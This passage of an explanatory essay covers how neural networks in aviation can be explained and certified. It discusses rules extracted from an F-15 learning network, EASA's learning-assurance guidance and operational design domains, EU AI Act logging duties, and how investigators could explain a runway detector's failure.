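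### Why boxes misstate the cells

A rule made of one interval per variable describes a box, but the cells have slanted borders because each border lies halfway between two reference points.

Picture a square in which two inputs each run from 0 to 4. One unit's reference point is at (1, 1) and the other's is at (3, 3). The border between their cells is the diagonal where the two inputs add up to 4. Suppose the training data contain six points:

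| Cell | Training points | Box |
|---|---|---|
| First, around (1, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 3.5), (3.5, 0) | Both inputs from 0 to 3.5 |
| Second, around (3, 3) | (4, 4), (0.5, 4), (4, 0.5) | Both inputs from 0.5 to 4 |

The first box includes (3, 3), the reference point of the second cell, and the second box includes (1, 1). More than half of the square lies in both boxes, so two rules apply there and give different answers. About 3% of the square lies in neither box. For example, the point (0.2, 3.7) belongs to the first cell, but no rule covers it.

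The printed flight rules have gaps of this kind too. The first ends at Mach 0.7738 and the second begins at Mach 0.77404. An aircraft flying between those speeds satisfies neither rule, although the network would still assign it to a cell.

Exact rules could describe the cells. In the square, the first cell's rule would be "the two inputs add up to less than 4". But with more inputs and more neighbors, each cell needs many such conditions, and most of them combine every input. Darrah and colleagues feared that these rules would be no easier to understand than the network's own weights.

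### Comparing the flight rules with the requirements

The F-15 project could compare the rules with a specification of the software and its interfaces, and with a separate interface document. Because the project was experimental, many of its requirements were too general to apply directly to a network. Darrah and colleagues describe several checks that the rules make possible.

The simplest check is to compare each rule's intervals with the permitted range of each input. Speed and altitude should never be zero in flight, so an interval that includes zero is worth examining. After a simulated failure, the network might also learn from conditions outside the expected range, and an interval that extends too far would show where engineers need more simulation.

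A reviewer can also check for smoothness by comparing the outputs of neighboring cells, since the derivatives should change gradually from one flight condition to the next. In the printed rules, the first output runs from 0.346 to 0.409 in one cell and from 0.406 to 0.478 in the next. The overlap is consistent with a smooth change, but the ranges are wide enough that the output could still jump from 0.35 to 0.47 at the border. In all three printed rules, two of the four outputs are exactly zero, and a reviewer would want the designers to explain why.

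One of the proposed checks may not work as described. Darrah and colleagues worried that a unit might start with a reference point of zero, which could distort the cells, and they expected the rules to reveal this. But their method takes the limits of each interval from the training inputs, not from the reference points, so if no training input is near zero, no interval will include zero. A unit that is never nearest to any input would produce no rule. An engineer could find a zero reference point more reliably by printing the reference points.

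Darrah and colleagues do not report finding any fault in the flight networks this way. They also had no measure of fidelity for the flight rules, because the rules give a range of outputs and the network gives a number, so the two can't simply be compared for a match. They planned to examine how much of the input space the rules covered and how much the boxes differed from the cells. They also suggested checking the rules with formal methods, but a proof about the rules, like the one for the Pong tree, wouldn't cover the network.

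### The European regulator's approach

European regulators have since taken an approach that doesn't depend on extracting rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is nonbinding guidance on what the agency expects to require. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that can act on their own while a person oversees and can override them (Level 2).

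Issue 02 keeps requirements for the system as a whole. For the trained parts, it introduces *learning assurance*, meaning planned and systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained part must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and work on data it has not seen and under all foreseeable conditions. Much of the evidence therefore concerns whether the data are correct, complete and representative.

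The developer must also define an *operational design domain*, the declared conditions under which the learned component is meant to work. For a hypothetical runway detector, these might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometers and no snow. The limits can depend on each other. For example, the detector might need better visibility when the sun is low. The developer uses the domain to choose training data and later to monitor whether operational data still fall within it. Aravantinos and Diehl noted that the operational design domain resembles the domain coverage model.

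EASA also limits how critical the learned part may be. Aviation software has a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept networks only at level C or below if they were trained on labeled examples, and only at level D if they were trained without labels. The weights must also be fixed at the time of approval, which would exclude the F-15 network that learned in flight, even if someone extracted rules from it.

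Issue 02 includes accident investigators among the groups that need explanations, alongside developers, certifiers and the people who operate the system. It calls for data recording to support investigations. It also accepts that a developer may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and provides for other ways to reduce the remaining risk.

### Where the proposals stand

In November 2025, EASA turned part of this guidance into its first proposed rules on AI, known as NPA 2025-07. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA plans a second proposal to apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA still had to respond to the comments as of September 10.

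The agency then released proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on June 3, 2026, and invited comments until August 12. This version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). As far as the public record shows, both documents were still proposals in early December 2026.

Adding symbolic AI brings in many of the programs described in earlier sections. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of EASA slides, lists expert systems and inductive logic programming as symbolic AI, which would cover MYCIN and the method that recovered the traffic-light rules. Combinations of symbolic AI and machine learning count as hybrid AI, and the slides give neuro-symbolic reasoning as an example. A driving system that applies fixed traffic rules to a network's concepts would also be hybrid AI.

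The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) reports that Issue 03 calls the system's operational domain and the design domain of its learned part a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that an output occurred within the declared limits instead of linking it to a rule. The word "proxy" comes from the blog post's account of Issue 03, but EASA's own statements are consistent with the idea. In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that a learned system's behavior may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements, and asks for evidence that the system works safely within its declared domain.

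The developer must still connect the domain to the network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, identifies this as a key remaining challenge. EASA sets objectives, but no regulatory guidelines explain how to meet them. A developer could declare that the runway detector works in light rain, include rainy images in the training data and still be unable to show where the network handles rain.

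### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation, including the system's design choices, training data and test results, before putting the system on the market (Article 11). The system must record events automatically throughout its life (Article 12) and be transparent enough for the organizations that use it to interpret its output (Article 13).

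For most systems, the Act requires a log of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system is working, but it doesn't list exactly what the log must contain. A log of inputs, outputs and times might well be enough, even though it would contain no reason for any output.

Article 86 of the Act comes closest to giving people a right to a reason. Anyone significantly affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III can ask the organization that made the decision to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. The list includes emergency patient triage, so a patient could ask why a hospital gave their case a low priority. But the hospital might be able to answer by giving the system's risk score and the doctor's reasons for following it, without knowing how a network arrived at the score.

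Most of these duties do not apply yet. As the law firm Cooley (2026) explains, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them because the technical standards were not ready:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the Annex III list, such as those for hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

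Most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to aviation products. Instead, the Act requires changes to aviation law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) adds the same paragraph to seven articles of the EU's aviation regulation. Under that paragraph, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when lawmakers adopt detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. The requirements include documentation and logging, but not Article 86. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first response to those requirements, so what an aircraft system must record will depend on the rules that follow from it.

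### Approving a function and explaining a decision

Authorities have good reason to approve some learned functions without a trace to detailed requirements. They already license pilots based on training and examinations, and restrict them to certain aircraft and conditions, without tracing their future decisions to written rules. Even a conventional trace provides only limited reasons, since it doesn't explain the 25-second limit. A runway detector might deserve similar trust if engineers have tested it throughout its declared domain and a pilot can ignore it.

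The amount of testing needed depends on how rare failures have to be. If a system completes n hours without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour, provided the tests resemble real use. Under aviation guidance, a major failure, the kind associated with level C, should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible in simulation. A catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion hours, and showing that would take 3 billion hours, or more than 300,000 years.

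Engineers cannot test conventional software for long enough at the highest levels either, so they rely on the trace, reviews and other evidence about how the software was built. A network without a trace lacks part of this evidence at the levels where testing is weakest, so EASA's decision to exclude levels A and B at first is easy to defend. Issue 02 explains the decision by the lack of experience and of accepted methods for the most demanding objectives.

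The tests also have to cover the domain. If ten conditions matter and each has ten ranges, there are 10 billion combinations, so even a large data set has no examples of most of them. Formal proofs like those for the collision avoidance networks can't fill these gaps, because nobody can state "finds the runway" as a condition on pixels.

An accident investigator has to explain individual failures. Suppose the runway detector misses a runway at dusk and the aircraft lands short. If the flight was inside the declared domain, the detector should have worked, but that doesn't explain why it failed. A detector that fails once in 100,000 landings may be failing at the rate predicted when it was approved, but the airline still needs to know whether to stop using it, and in what conditions.

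With conventional software, the investigator can find the line that produced the output and the requirement behind it. Either the code departs from the requirement or the requirement was wrong, and each has an obvious remedy. For the detector, the substitutes offer a less direct route:

1. **Check the domain.** Was every declared condition met, including any that depend on each other?
2. **Check the data.** How many training images showed a runway at dusk, and did any show this type of runway lighting?
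3. **Rerun the network.** Does it find the runway if someone brightens the image or removes the glare from a wet surface?
4. **Go back through the versions.** Did an earlier version find it, and what did the engineers change afterwards?

Suppose a detector fails on an image of a wet runway at dusk. Only four training images show those conditions, the detector succeeds without the glare, and the fault first appeared when engineers removed a set of older images. These facts would give a useful explanation of the failure, although they contain no if-then rule. The engineers could test the explanation by restoring the images and retraining. So the investigator doesn't necessarily need a readable network, but does need a log that records more than the detector's output.

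This route can also fail to give an answer, because the data may include plenty of similar images and several different edits may each make the detector succeed. The comparison with pilots is less helpful here than it seems. Investigators can question a pilot, but Clancey's physicians often couldn't explain the rules they followed, and a pilot's account may be no more reliable. Investigators can judge a pilot's mistake against procedures that other pilots also follow, but the detector has no such procedure unless its developers wrote one down.

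Domain limits and tests seem a reasonable basis for approving a function like runway detection at the lower levels, as long as the aircraft records enough to rerun the decision. Giving up the trace is harder to justify for a function that began as written logic, because the developer can keep the source rules or the table, run them on the recorded inputs after an accident, and show the investigator whether the network departed from them.

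Recovered rules could help in either case, but developers would first have to show that they are sound evidence. EASA proposes that an AI tool should be qualified, at a level that matches the risk, if an organization relies on its output for safety without fully and independently checking it. If regulators apply that principle to rule extraction, a developer could not put rules like the F-15's into a certification file until someone had measured how well they match the network's behavior in flight.
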